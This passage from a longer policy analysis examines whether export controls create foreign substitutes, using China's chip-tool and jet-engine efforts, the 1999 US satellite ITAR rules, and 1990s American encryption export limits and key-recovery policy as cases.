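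Allen replies that such events increased the desire for Chinese tools, and that desire alone does not produce them. The distinction is fair, but YMTC also gave Chinese toolmakers a large and demanding customer to work with, which is much of what a new supplier lacks.

YMTC acted out of fear of future controls, so its campaign should count as an effect of controls. Clayton and colleagues' model would also predict this response, since its customers protect themselves against a threat before anyone carries it out. This makes Allen's other evidence look weaker. If uncontrolled companies are also afraid, comparing them with controlled companies will miss much of the effect. And if the fear began with ZTE, the research figures include only about three years of growth before it, from 2015 to 2018.

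CSIS has published both readings. Its later study of China's localization drive finds that the controls imposed from 2022 "clearly accelerated" an effort already under way.

Allen's argument about what to do next is stronger. He believes that no change in American policy would now persuade China to give up replacing American chip tools. If he is right, the United States cannot undo the effects of the fear it caused in 2018 by selling more. That reasoning applies to China's chip industry but not necessarily to other countries or technologies, where buyers may still be deciding how far to trust an American supplier.

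### Why some technologies resist copying

A country that wants a substitute and funds its development may still not get one for a very long time. Political scientists used to assume that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader spent years inventing. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this was true of weapons a century ago but is much less true now.

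They compare Germany's attempt to match a British battleship with China's attempt to match an American stealth fighter. Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought* in 1906 and made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, yet it matched the new type within three to five years and improved on parts of it. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had Russian help, a fast-growing economy and about fifty terabytes of stolen American data, including designs for stealth fighters. Some twenty years later, its J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22.

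Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, and engineers find many of these problems only by building and testing. In 1906 a country could use its general industrial skills to build a battleship. Today it needs laboratories, test sites and workers trained for one kind of product before it can make much use of a stolen design.

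Much of what those workers know is tacit, meaning they learned it on the job and cannot fully write it down. The United States discovered this when it tried to remake a material used in its nuclear warheads. Few records survived, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. No single person knows enough to pass on the whole design of a modern weapon, either. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a rival that recruited one of them would get only a small part of their combined knowledge.

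A product is also harder to copy when the tools or components that specialised suppliers provide must be copied first. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but the work required milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets could build. Chinese toolmakers have a similar problem when they lose access to foreign components.

People also get better at difficult production by doing it. Gilli and Gilli cite figures showing that shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90 percent of their best productivity. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and a study begun only six years later estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion. This should worry a controlling country too, because a company that loses enough orders may lose some of its skill as well as its revenue.

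### Jet engines

In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey military jet engine, and both sides expected production to start in about ten years. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, reports that the line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013. Even with permission, equipment and support from the manufacturer, China needed 37 years to make an engine that was by then very old.

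China spent some $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on an engine for its combat aircraft, but this did not quickly close the gap with Western engines. Holderness and colleagues report that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones, and that Chinese firms still imported the most complex machine tools from countries such as Germany and Japan. They also found that China had not made good use of stolen manufacturing data.

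China has since begun to overcome this bottleneck. It began developing the WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20, in the late 1990s, and an early version exploded in a ground test in 2015. In January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*, the J-20's manufacturer released pictures of a new aircraft that appeared to be flying with it. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports limited production. The WS-15 fits well with Gilli and Gilli's argument that a rising power could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. They did not predict that it would never catch up.

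Civilian engines show that a bottleneck can provide leverage for decades. The C919, China's new airliner, flies on an engine made by a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. During a trade dispute in 2025, the United States suspended exports of this engine and later resumed them. In the Chinese news report *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, Yu (2026) says that a domestic replacement has completed most of its tests and should be certified in 2027 or 2028. China would then have to test it on the C919. An engineer quoted in the report says that the aim is a secure supply and more choice for airlines, and that China does not need to replace every imported engine. Even a modest share of the market could meet that aim and remove much of the threat from another suspension.

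If China took 37 years to make a jet engine it had a licence to build, it might also learn less from a purchased submarine than Allen supposes. The case against selling assumes that buyers learn quickly from foreign products, while the case for lasting bottlenecks assumes that they learn slowly. Perhaps the speed depends on the buyer's existing skill, since China had far less industry to learn with in 1976 than it has now. The Tesla example suggests that working alongside foreign engineers matters too. If so, controls on training and repairs may protect a lead better than controls on the machines alone.

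The comparison with weapons is also limited because a developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Gilli and Gilli explain in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a stealth aircraft competes directly with enemy radar, so a couple of loose fasteners can reveal it and a second-best aircraft may be worth little. Their argument therefore gives more reason to expect a long wait for parity in chipmaking tools than a long wait for a usable AI chip.

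### Using the leverage while it lasts

If a supplier's leverage will run out anyway, it loses something by waiting to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would need 12 years to replace a technology if it could keep buying it, and 9 years under a ban. The ban would end the supplier's leverage three years earlier. If the years that matter most all fall within the first nine, the supplier gains by acting at once, because the lost years hardly matter. But if they fall in years ten to twelve, its leverage will be gone when it needs it.

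Someone can therefore accept that controls speed up substitution and still support them, if they expect the decisive period to come before the substitutes do. In his testimony, Allen quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that AI might have all human cognitive abilities within five to ten years. Allen also calls computing power America's largest single advantage over China. He advises Washington to worry less about changing China's goals and more about making them as expensive and complicated to achieve as possible. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, spoke of achieving much of the policy's aim in five or six years.

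A country that expects to lose its leverage has as much reason to bargain with it as to deny access. It could offer access now in return for a concession, such as a safety practice it wants the buyer to adopt, whereas a ban uses the same leverage to delay the buyer.

The value of a delay depends on what the leading country does with it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says tighter chip controls are meant to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time, but argues that controls alone will largely fail to do this. CSIS's study of the limits of chip controls says that American leadership also needs comprehensive industrial and research policies, and warns that China's subsidies could produce technology that leapfrogs what the controls protect. *Balancing the Ledger* goes further and calls the idea that the allies can significantly slow China's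 chip industry "a hypothesis—nothing more", but it predates much of the evidence on EUV.

American companies have been building, and Allen cites a forecast that five of them would invest more than $450 billion in AI in 2026. But the controls seem to have delayed Chinese chip factories much more than Chinese AI models. AI Frontiers concluded in mid-2025 that the controls had severely restricted chipmaking and kept Chinese firms from building much AI infrastructure abroad, while Chinese models had kept improving almost as fast. For the delay to improve safety, developers and governments would also have to use the time for safety work, which an export ban doesn't require.

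### Telling the two views apart

In 2026 the United States permitted sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, to China. Supporters of such sales hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. But the Chinese government blocked the purchases. On 22 April Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Eye on China's newsletter *Where Are They Now*.

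This counts against the view that renewed sales will restore dependence, and it is what Allen would have expected. But it does not show that past controls made no difference, because a government that had always wanted independence would refuse the chips, and so might one that had learned in 2018 and 2022 how suddenly supplies could stop.

The timing of companies' decisions would be more informative. If state plans drive substitution, Chinese chipmakers should replace foreign tools at a pace that follows subsidies and technical progress. If fear of controls drives it, replacement should jump after the ZTE case and each major new control, including at companies that no control covered. Another test would compare tools that are about equally hard to make but were restricted by the United States at different times. Faster Chinese gains in the tools restricted first would count against Allen's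 argument.

The 2015 roadmap offers one more check, because its deadlines predate the modern controls. A Chinese EUV machine in commercial use well before 2030 would suggest that the controls had sped up China's progress. If it came years late, the controls might have slowed China, or the planners might have been too optimistic. Chinese results on the roadmap's other targets, especially for products the United States never restricted, could show how optimistic the planners were.

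## Did American satellite rules create their foreign competitors?

The American share of the world satellite market fell after the United States tightened its export rules in 1999. Critics of export controls often cite this fall, along with Alcatel's ITAR-free satellites, as evidence that unilateral controls reduce the leverage of the country that imposes them. The case is good evidence if the rules caused the fall. But satellites take years to build, and about half of the fall in America's share of revenue came from satellites that customers had mostly ordered before the rules changed.

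### How satellites moved between two sets of rules

In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American commercial satellites. According to Mahon's *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2008), China could launch nine satellites over six years if it charged prices comparable to American ones and protected American technology. Washington later signed a similar agreement with Russia. Mahon writes that the United States also used these agreements to secure non-proliferation commitments from both countries. After the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress banned Chinese launches of American satellites unless the president waived the ban. Presidents went on to issue at least seven waivers.

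The State Department controlled satellites as arms until 1992, when President George H. W. Bush moved the less advanced commercial ones to the Commerce Department. President Clinton moved the rest in March 1996, although State kept control of the technology for making them.

Two American-made satellites were destroyed in failed Chinese rocket launches in 1995 and 1996. An insurance broker refused to cover further launches until the Chinese launch company explained what had gone wrong, so the company invited outside experts to review its investigation. The reviewers included engineers from Hughes and Loral, which had made the satellites, but no American official. The Defense Department later concluded that the reviewers had very likely led China to the true cause of the 1996 failure. American officials feared that the advice could also improve China's ballistic missiles. Loral, Lockheed Martin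 and Boeing, which had since bought Hughes, agreed to pay fines totalling $65 million.

Congress responded by putting all commercial satellites and their parts back under ITAR from 15 March 1999. As Hoffner points out, the violations mainly concerned advice about a rocket, and the Commerce licences for the satellites had never covered such advice. Congress also took away the president's power to reclassify satellites, which made them the only goods with civilian uses that the law required officials to treat as arms, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). A president could still approve individual sales but could no longer offer another country looser satellite rules in return for a concession.

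Alcatel's satellite business introduced an ITAR-free model in 2002 and later became part of Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company. Thales Alenia Space had abandoned the product line by 2013. In November 2014, a reform returned control of most commercial satellite exports to the Commerce Department.

### What American companies reported

The best-known evidence against the rules comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Officials sent a compulsory questionnaire to 274 American space companies and business units, and 202 replied. The companies estimated that ITAR licensing had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. That was equal to about 1 percent of the industry's revenue but 17 percent of its foreign sales.

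Officials had refused only about 1 percent of the licence applications, and the companies blamed most of the lost sales on delay. They needed the State Department's approval before they could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. Most of their foreign customers were in allied countries. The United States was therefore losing sales that it was willing to approve, and it wanted no concession from the buyers.

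The 2006 Space Review article *The effects of export control on the space industry* gives examples of American companies losing satellite orders over export rules. Arabsat, a satellite operator, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003 instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that the rules would delay delivery. Telesat, a Canadian operator, also turned to Astrium after tiring of the paperwork.

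The second government survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), collected 3,780 responses, 995 of them from organisations that used the licensing system to export space products or services. It found that 223 respondents believed American rules had encouraged foreign firms to offer ITAR-free products, and 128 believed the rules had helped create foreign competitors. Respondents put their lost sales from 2009 to 2012 at between $988 million and $2 billion, or about $250 million to $500 million a year, compared with $588 million a year in the earlier survey. The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, but the later one reached far more organisations and still found lower annual losses, so there is no sign that the annual damage was growing.

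Both surveys asked American companies how much they had lost to rules that many of them wanted relaxed. Burris (2010), in *Tilting at windmills*, a master's thesis in law, warns against taking such answers at face value. He adds that European manufacturers had a motive to complain about ITAR, because damaging its reputation made their ITAR-free advertising more effective. The surveys did not ask foreign customers why they had bought elsewhere. The 2014 questionnaire also gave respondents a list of eight harms to choose from, which may have prompted some of the complaints.

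Marion Blakey, then head of the Aerospace Industries Association, a lobbying group, wrote in Breaking Defense in 2012 that the United States had lost $21 billion in satellite manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the annual losses that companies reported in a government survey covering 2003 to 2006. The survey left out contracts that companies never pursued, but those would have to be very large to explain the difference.

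### Why the market-share figures disagree

Writers on the subject give very different figures for the fall in the American share of the market, partly because they count different things. The 2007 study alone contains three versions:

| American share of | Launched before 1999 | Launched 1999–2001 | Launched 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites of all kinds | 63% | 52% | 42% |
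| Commercial communications satellites, by number | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Commercial communications satellites in geosynchronous orbit, by number | 72% | 66% | 62% |

(The revenue figures begin in 1996 and the others in 1994. The often-quoted fall from 63 to 41 percent leaves out 2006.)

Revenue includes sales to governments, which usually buy from manufacturers in their own countries. The second measure excludes government satellites but counts a small commercial communications satellite the same as a large one. In the late 1990s American companies built dozens of small ones for the low-orbit networks Iridium and Globalstar, which raised the American share for a few years. The third measure covers only communications satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation. These satellites are large and expensive, and they were Alcatel's main business. On this measure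 the American share fell by 10 percentage points, about half as much as on the other two.

The Space Review reports a fall from 83 percent to 50 percent for commercial satellites only. The 83 percent is close to the table's 84 percent, so the low-orbit networks probably raised it too.

Blakey's article reports the largest fall, from about 70 percent to less than 30 percent by 2008. She attributes these figures to CSIS and describes them as the American share of "space commerce", but doesn't say what that includes. They are hard to reconcile with the government's study, which found that American companies had about 60 percent of the world market for space products and services in 2006. Of all the figures here, Blakey's deserve the least weight.

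CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002) reports that imports made up 19 percent of the spacecraft, satellites and parts used in the United States in 1998, 49 percent in 1999 and more than 40 percent in each of the next two years. CSIS's satellite commission treated this increase as a sign of damage from the new rules. But the biggest change came in the year the rules took effect, and the industry moves slowly, which suggests that the rules were not the only cause. The commission acknowledged that exchange rates, new suppliers and European industrial policy had also contributed to the American decline.

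### Hoffner's five objections

Hoffner's most damaging objection is that much of the decline in the American share of revenue came from orders placed before the rules changed. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least two or three years after the order. Most satellites launched from 1999 to 2001 had therefore been ordered before March 1999. Over those three years, the American share fell by 11 of the 21 percentage points it would lose by 2006. For satellites in geosynchronous orbit, it fell by 6 of 10 points. Some buyers may have seen the change coming, since Congress passed the law in 1998, but the new rules cannot explain much of this early decline.

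The dates are even stronger evidence against the claim that ITAR-free satellites caused the fall. The first one launched in April 2005, so the revenue figures for 2002 to 2004 include none of them. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. If that figure counts satellites at launch, as is usual, Alcatel gained all of this share before launching any ITAR-free satellites.

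Hoffner also uses the delay to question the period before 1999 as a baseline. Many satellites launched from 1996 to 1998 date from the early 1990s, when ITAR still applied to them, and American companies did very well in those years. This part of the objection is weaker because some satellites had moved to Commerce by 1992, and the law that restored ITAR made it more burdensome than before. The Departments of Defense and State explain that the government now had to monitor American companies' technical exchanges for many foreign launches, at the companies' expense.

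The American share also recovered without any change in the rules. According to Hoffner, it was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, when ITAR still applied. On these figures, William Reinsch was wrong when he told Via Satellite in 2011 that the share was "permanently lost". He later warned of similar losses in chips.

However, the 69 percent share is weaker evidence of a recovery than it looks. Hoffner takes it from the Satellite Industry Association, whose revenue figures included government satellites, at least up to 2006. The Pentagon buys from American companies whatever the export rules are, so several expensive military launches in one year can raise the American share even if no foreign customer has returned. In the same 2011 article, Via Satellite cited research for the same association and reported that the share was just above 50 percent. A share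 that moves this much in two years cannot show a lasting recovery, though it does rule out a steady decline. Hoffner also concedes that the share might have been even higher under looser rules.

The collapse of the telecommunications boom probably explains part of the fall. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt in the early 2000s, according to Hoffner, and another American company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned network. The government's study found that world revenue from making satellites stayed roughly flat. But the collapse hit the American customers of American manufacturers especially hard, which would reduce the American share in a way that a general worldwide slump would not. The effect is clearest in the number of commercial communications satellites launched, where the American share fell by 19 points with the low-orbit networks included and by only 10 in geosynchronous orbit.

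Hoffner is right that ITAR-free satellites were not really free of ITAR, but this has a different implication from the one he draws. The State Department spent several years investigating the version of the Spacebus 4000 satellite that Thales sold as ITAR-free. In August 2013, according to SpaceNews, Thales announced that American suppliers had been wrongly labelling controlled parts as commercial goods since about 2000. The State Department blamed the suppliers, not Thales. Thales had previously complained that American officials were adding ordinary parts to the arms list to stop it selling satellites to China.

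Buyers thought Thales's satellite was ITAR-free, and some chose it for that reason, so the rules did affect customers even though parts were mislabelled. But more than a decade after the rules changed, Thales's flagship alternative still depended on American parts, and the State Department's investigation helped end the product line. Astrium never tried to do without such parts. Colin Paynter, its head of strategy, told Via Satellite in 2011 that the market for ITAR-free products was a niche and that avoiding American components would mean accepting lower quality.

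Some customers also had reason to buy ITAR-free satellites because they could launch them on cheaper Chinese rockets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a satellite without American parts that the European operator Eutelsat planned to launch on a Chinese rocket in 2010. The Chinese bid was as much as 40 percent below those of Western competitors. American parts would have ruled out the Chinese launch, however quickly the State Department handled the application.

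Finally, Europe and China had their own reasons to build satellites, including security, jobs and not wanting to depend on American navigation signals. Hoffner notes that both were testing navigation satellites by 2002. Burris adds national pride and profit to these reasons, and quotes a 2007 study for the American government that found no "compelling case" that export controls explained the lost share. The study pointed instead to more capable foreign competitors and the industry's normal cycles.

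This last objection defeats the claim that the rules created America's competitors. European companies had built 9 percent of the commercial communications satellites launched from 1994 to 1998, before the rules changed, and their governments planned to support them anyway. But ITAR could also have encouraged European competition, and there is direct evidence that it did so in components. American companies told the government that the European Space Agency had instructed European firms to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid for substitutes. The 2007 study reports that, after the agency spent a year examining ITAR's effects, engineers redesigned a star tracker, which determines the direction a spacecraft is pointing, to use French parts instead of American ones. CSIS described another case in 2002. A European satellite builder wanted $50 million worth of electronic modules,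 but an American company could not get a licence in time to bid, and the order went to European and Japanese suppliers.

ITAR thus seems to have influenced which parts Europeans bought more than whether Europe built satellites. It may explain some of the American share lost after 2001, but in geosynchronous orbit that loss was only 4 percentage points, and the telecommunications crash and European industrial policy also contributed to it.

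Substitute parts can weaken American leverage even when they have little effect on market share. American companies told the government that ITAR-free products strengthened their competitors' position in negotiations. The Departments of Defense and State also noticed that the United States learns less about what foreign companies are building when those companies stop buying American parts.

### China after the reform

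The rules had their clearest effect in China. The Space Review reported in 2006 that no Chinese operator had ordered a satellite subject to American rules since 1999, while European and Israeli companies had won more than six Chinese orders. It put the American loss at $1.5 billion to $3 billion. These orders are easier to attribute to the rules than a change in the world market would be, because American companies could not compete for the Chinese orders.

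China also developed its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4. By 2006 it had sold the design to Nigeria and Venezuela, which The Space Review says were wary of American export policy. China had its own reasons to build such a satellite, but the American rules kept some competitors out of the Chinese market and gave the DFH-4 a selling point abroad.

The 2014 reform did not reopen that market. Congress had given the president back the power to reclassify satellites, but only if exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism remained banned, according to the FAA's *Space Export Controls Update* (2014). Commerce's usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply to satellites going to China. Hoffner quotes Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who helped run the reform, explaining that no American part could go to China, however minor, even inside a foreign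 satellite. So a European company that wanted to sell satellites to China or launch them there still had to avoid American parts altogether. In 2020 Hoffner found that American companies were still shut out of the market.

The reform is therefore weak evidence on whether a country can regain lost leverage by relaxing its controls. It made trade easier with allies, who had kept buying American parts anyway, but left the ban in place for China, which had lost access. China no longer had anything to gain from the 1988 bargain, in which Washington had offered launch business in return for commitments. Whatever China did, its rockets could not carry American satellites unless Congress changed the law.

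European governments have since applied some of the thinking behind ITAR-free products to their rules for buying weapons. In May 2025, the European Union adopted SAFE, a €150 billion programme of defence loans. For products bought with the loans, components from the Union, its partners in the European Economic Area or Ukraine must make up at least 65 percent of the total component cost. For more complex equipment, such as air defences and large drones, the manufacturer must also be free to change the design without restrictions from any other country.

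These conditions do not require ITAR-free equipment. A missile could meet the 65 percent rule and still contain an American part that brings it under ITAR. The design condition comes closer, because a manufacturer that needs US approval to modify a product may not meet it. European governments want more independence from American suppliers than they did when Astrium called ITAR-free products a niche. But the loan rules do not show how much ITAR-free equipment governments will buy, especially where the American parts are better, as they are for satellites.

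## Encryption rules and products that anyone could copy

To replace an American satellite part, a European company had to design, build and test a new one. Encryption software is far easier to replace, because textbooks explain the mathematics and a finished program, like the downloadable weights of an AI model, costs almost nothing to copy. Export controls should therefore be most likely to fail quickly here. American controls in the 1990s failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who sought it. But they kept it out of most of the software that people abroad used every day, and foreign companies did not replace that software while the controls lasted.

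### Why 40-bit keys were weak

An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of binary digits, or bits. Anyone who intercepts the message can try every key until one works. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long. The table lists some public attacks of the period, with figures from the National Research Council, the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* and Wolfe's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (1998).

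| Key length | Possible keys | Public attacks by trying keys |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 8 days on about 120 workstations (1995); 3.5 hours (1997) |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 96 days on 78,000 computers (1997); 56 hours on one $210,000 machine (1998) |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | none |

From 1992, American companies could easily export mass-market software if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind this limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In 1995 Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French research institute, broke a 40-bit message of the kind Netscape's web browser sent to online shops. He pointed out that many people had access to as much computing power as he used.

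The limit affected Americans too. Two versions of a program cost more to sell and support than one, so some companies sold the weak version everywhere. Netscape sold Americans a boxed copy of the strong version of its browser but offered only the weak version as a download, and far more Americans used the download.

### From munition to ordinary product

Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department, which treated encryption as a munition. The government then loosened the rules in stages.

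| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys moves to the Commerce Department |
| December 1996 | Commerce takes over all commercial encryption and allows 56-bit exports by companies that promise key recovery |
| December 1998 | Commerce drops that promise as a condition for 56-bit products |
| January 2000 | Companies may export retail products of any key length after a technical review, except to seven countries |

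Treating information as a munition led to some odd results. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a disk of encryption programs already printed in a book. The State Department refused, although the book itself was in the public domain, and a judge dismissed Karn's challenge. In another case, a court held that the Constitution protects the text of such programs as speech, and a federal appeals court upheld that ruling in May 1999.

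When encryption controls moved to the Commerce Department in 1996, President Clinton exempted them from the department's usual requirement to consider foreign availability, which could have made the rules respond to foreign competition. In an order quoted in *Encryption*, by the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), he declared that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad. He added that the government could not discuss foreign products in public or in court without revealing secrets. Critics of the controls had to make their case with the foreign products they could find themselves.

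### What a count of products can show

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated a survey that Trusted Information Systems (TIS), an American security company, had begun in 1993. The new team, based at George Washington University, posted requests to mailing lists and read trade publications, but found most of its new products by searching the web. In three weeks it brought the count to 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up 23 percent from 656 in December 1997, about a year and a half earlier. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the work. Congress heard the findings in June 1999, three months before the administration announced that it would lift most controls.

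The count clearly shows that companies in many countries could make encryption products, but the growth figure is less reliable. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the team discovered a company founded in 1996, and some of its products may have been on sale before the previous count. The web was also growing fast, which would have increased demand for encryption under any export rules. The team did not update the American total of 963 products, so we cannot tell from the survey whether foreign companies were gaining on American ones.

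A count of products also leaves out their sales and quality. Hoffman and colleagues could confirm that 167 of the 805 products used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The National Research Council reported that in 1996 TIS had brochures for all the products in its survey but had obtained fewer than 10 percent of the products. The council's committee read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found elementary mistakes. One British product accepted a key made from a single character, which an attacker could guess almost at once, however good the algorithm.

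The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had already taken a different approach in a study completed in 1995, for which the NSA acquired and tested 28 foreign products from 10 countries. In a notice from the privacy group EPIC, Banisar (1996) reproduced the public summary, in which the government had blacked out the detailed results. The only finding in the accompanying press release was that some products were less secure than advertised. The Bureau of Export Administration later asserted that American encryption was superior on the whole, but nobody outside the government could check this without the test results.

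The public evidence gives little support to the bureau's claim. The National Research Council had no reason to believe that American specialist security products were better on average than foreign ones, and Hoffman and colleagues judged the two comparable. In 1997 the American government invited cryptographers to propose a replacement for its 56-bit standard. Ten of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and in October 2000 the government chose a Belgian design.

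In the joint study, every general-purpose program with encryption that officials found, such as a word processor or database, was American. Foreign companies competed mainly in specialist security products, often in their home markets. American embassies gathered opinions in 31 countries. Sources in 14 thought the controls limited American market share, while sources in seven saw little or no effect. Only sources in Switzerland, Denmark and the United Kingdom reported a falling American share.

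The officials also sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies, and 36 encryption producers completed it. Only one could give specific examples of a foreign competitor winning a sale because the US government had refused a licence. William Reinsch, who later warned about lost chip sales, was then the Commerce official in charge of export controls. In his testimony to Congress, *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, Reinsch (1996) called the response disappointing and concluded that many companies could not or would not put a figure on their losses. But refusals were bound to be rare, because many companies had weakened their products to qualify for export or had given up on foreign sales without applying.

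### Companies that advertised their freedom from American rules

Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks software that could raise a weak American browser's encryption to 128 bits while a customer was connected. According to a 1998 report by a committee advising the Commerce Department, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, Brokat had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption accounted for at most a tenth of its revenue, so stronger encryption had helped it sell much other software. In May 1997 Commerce began to allow exports of home-banking software with keys of any length, which removed part of Brokat's advantage. Two years later Brokat was still reporting quarterly sales 125 percent higher than a year earlier.

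This is good evidence that a control can give a foreign competitor a start that outlasts the control. But Brokat did not replace the American browsers. Its customers kept using them, and Netscape was one of its business partners.

Data Fellows, a Finnish company, told customers that its encryption came from Europe and therefore escaped ITAR. (It still said this in 1999, more than two years after commercial encryption had left ITAR.) Its sales rose from $3.3 million in 1995 to $14.1 million in 1997. American rules probably explain only part of this growth, because the company also sold antivirus software and its customers included NASA and the US Air Force, which could legally buy strong encryption at home.

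Other foreign products were copies of American ones. Network Associates owned Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an American program with 128-bit keys, but could not export it. In March 1998 the company announced that a Swiss company had built its own version from a printed book, which was legal to export. A Dutch company sold that version under the PGP name.

Netscape published its browser's source code the same month, after removing the encryption to comply with the rules. Wolfe, who taught computer security in New Zealand, reports that Australian and British programmers had a version with strong encryption ready 15 hours later.

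### The bargain over key recovery

The Clinton administration also tried to use export permission to change how American companies designed their products. It wanted them to adopt key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare copy of each encryption key and must give it to investigators with legal authority to ask for it. Industry had already rejected the Clipper chip, a 1993 proposal under which two government agencies would have held the keys. Under the new plan, private companies could hold them.

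On 30 December, the government published rules in the Federal Register (1996) that made access conditional on a design feature, key recovery. A company could export 56-bit products at once if it committed to developing key recovery. It had to submit a plan, and officials would renew its permission every six months if it was making progress. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. After two years, companies would have to stop exporting 56-bit products without key recovery.

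Companies quickly made the promise. In the first year, 40 submitted plans, and officials approved 32 and rejected none. Netscape promised to develop key-recovery software, according to Washington Technology (1997), and TIS said it had already done so. IBM, Apple and others formed a coalition to build a system that would meet the government's criteria. Altman and McGlone explained in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that some businesses might want key recovery for their own purposes, such as tracing misconduct by their staff.

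But only eight companies had submitted products for review, and officials had approved four products, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's report on 1997. Some members of an industry alliance for key recovery also joined Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied against making it compulsory. In the spring of 1998 William Daley, then commerce secretary, said that the policy was right but its implementation had failed. In September the administration announced that it would drop the commitment for 56-bit products, and it issued the new rule on 31 December, just before the two years ran out.

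One reason for the failure was that the government's reward, permission to export 56-bit encryption, lost value. It was worth having in 1996, but by July 1998 a single machine could find a 56-bit key in less than three days. A company that delivered key recovery could export much stronger encryption, but it then had to find customers. Altman and McGlone asked whether a French company would accept software that could give its keys to an American organisation, or whether an American company would accept the French equivalent. Foreign competitors took advantage of this distrust. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, promised customers that its products had no back doors, and Germany's Utimaco guaranteed that no national rule required anyone to deposit a key.

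The administration also needed other governments to adopt key recovery, because customers could otherwise avoid it by buying abroad. It did not persuade those governments. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, issued guidelines that permitted key recovery without endorsing it. The European Commission expressed strong reservations. Canada, Finland, Germany and France later announced that they were relaxing or abolishing their own key-recovery rules.

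The timing of the exchange made matters worse, because companies received permission to export at the start and had to deliver the difficult part later. They had good reason to doubt that the government would enforce the deadline, since doing so would have meant stopping exports by some of the country's largest hardware and software companies at once.

The bargain may still have had some effect on design. The 1998 rules made it easier to export "recoverable" products, which let a company's network administrator read the unscrambled data without involving a third party. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), industry had promoted such products since 1998. But many were ordinary routers and firewalls already on the market, so the rules seem to have encouraged a feature that business customers wanted anyway.

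### Whether the controls bought time

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected their ability to read foreign communications to decline in the long run, and they wanted the controls to delay that decline. Because the controls were not meant to keep encryption from foreigners for good, the ease of copying it is not a decisive objection to them.

The council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the rules limited the encryption they could sell abroad. Few foreign companies offered general-purpose programs with encryption built in. A separate security program is less convenient, so people use it less, and large companies were reluctant to rely on free software that had no reputable supplier. The weak encryption in popular American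 programs could therefore matter more to the NSA than hundreds of strong products that few people installed.

The controls could do little about the best-equipped targets, because major powers made their own encryption, some of it already unbreakable in practice. The council also noted that few Americans used encryption even though they could legally buy strong products, so lack of interest probably explained part of the slow spread abroad. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually, starting with 56-bit products, but not abolishing them.

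Export limits kept the encryption in mass-market software weak for about eight years, from 1992 to 2000. They probably delayed the use of strong encryption abroad by less than that, because most people had little need for encryption until they began to shop and bank online in the mid-1990s. For an intelligence agency, even a few years of readable messages may have made the limits worthwhile. There is no public record of what the NSA learned from those messages.

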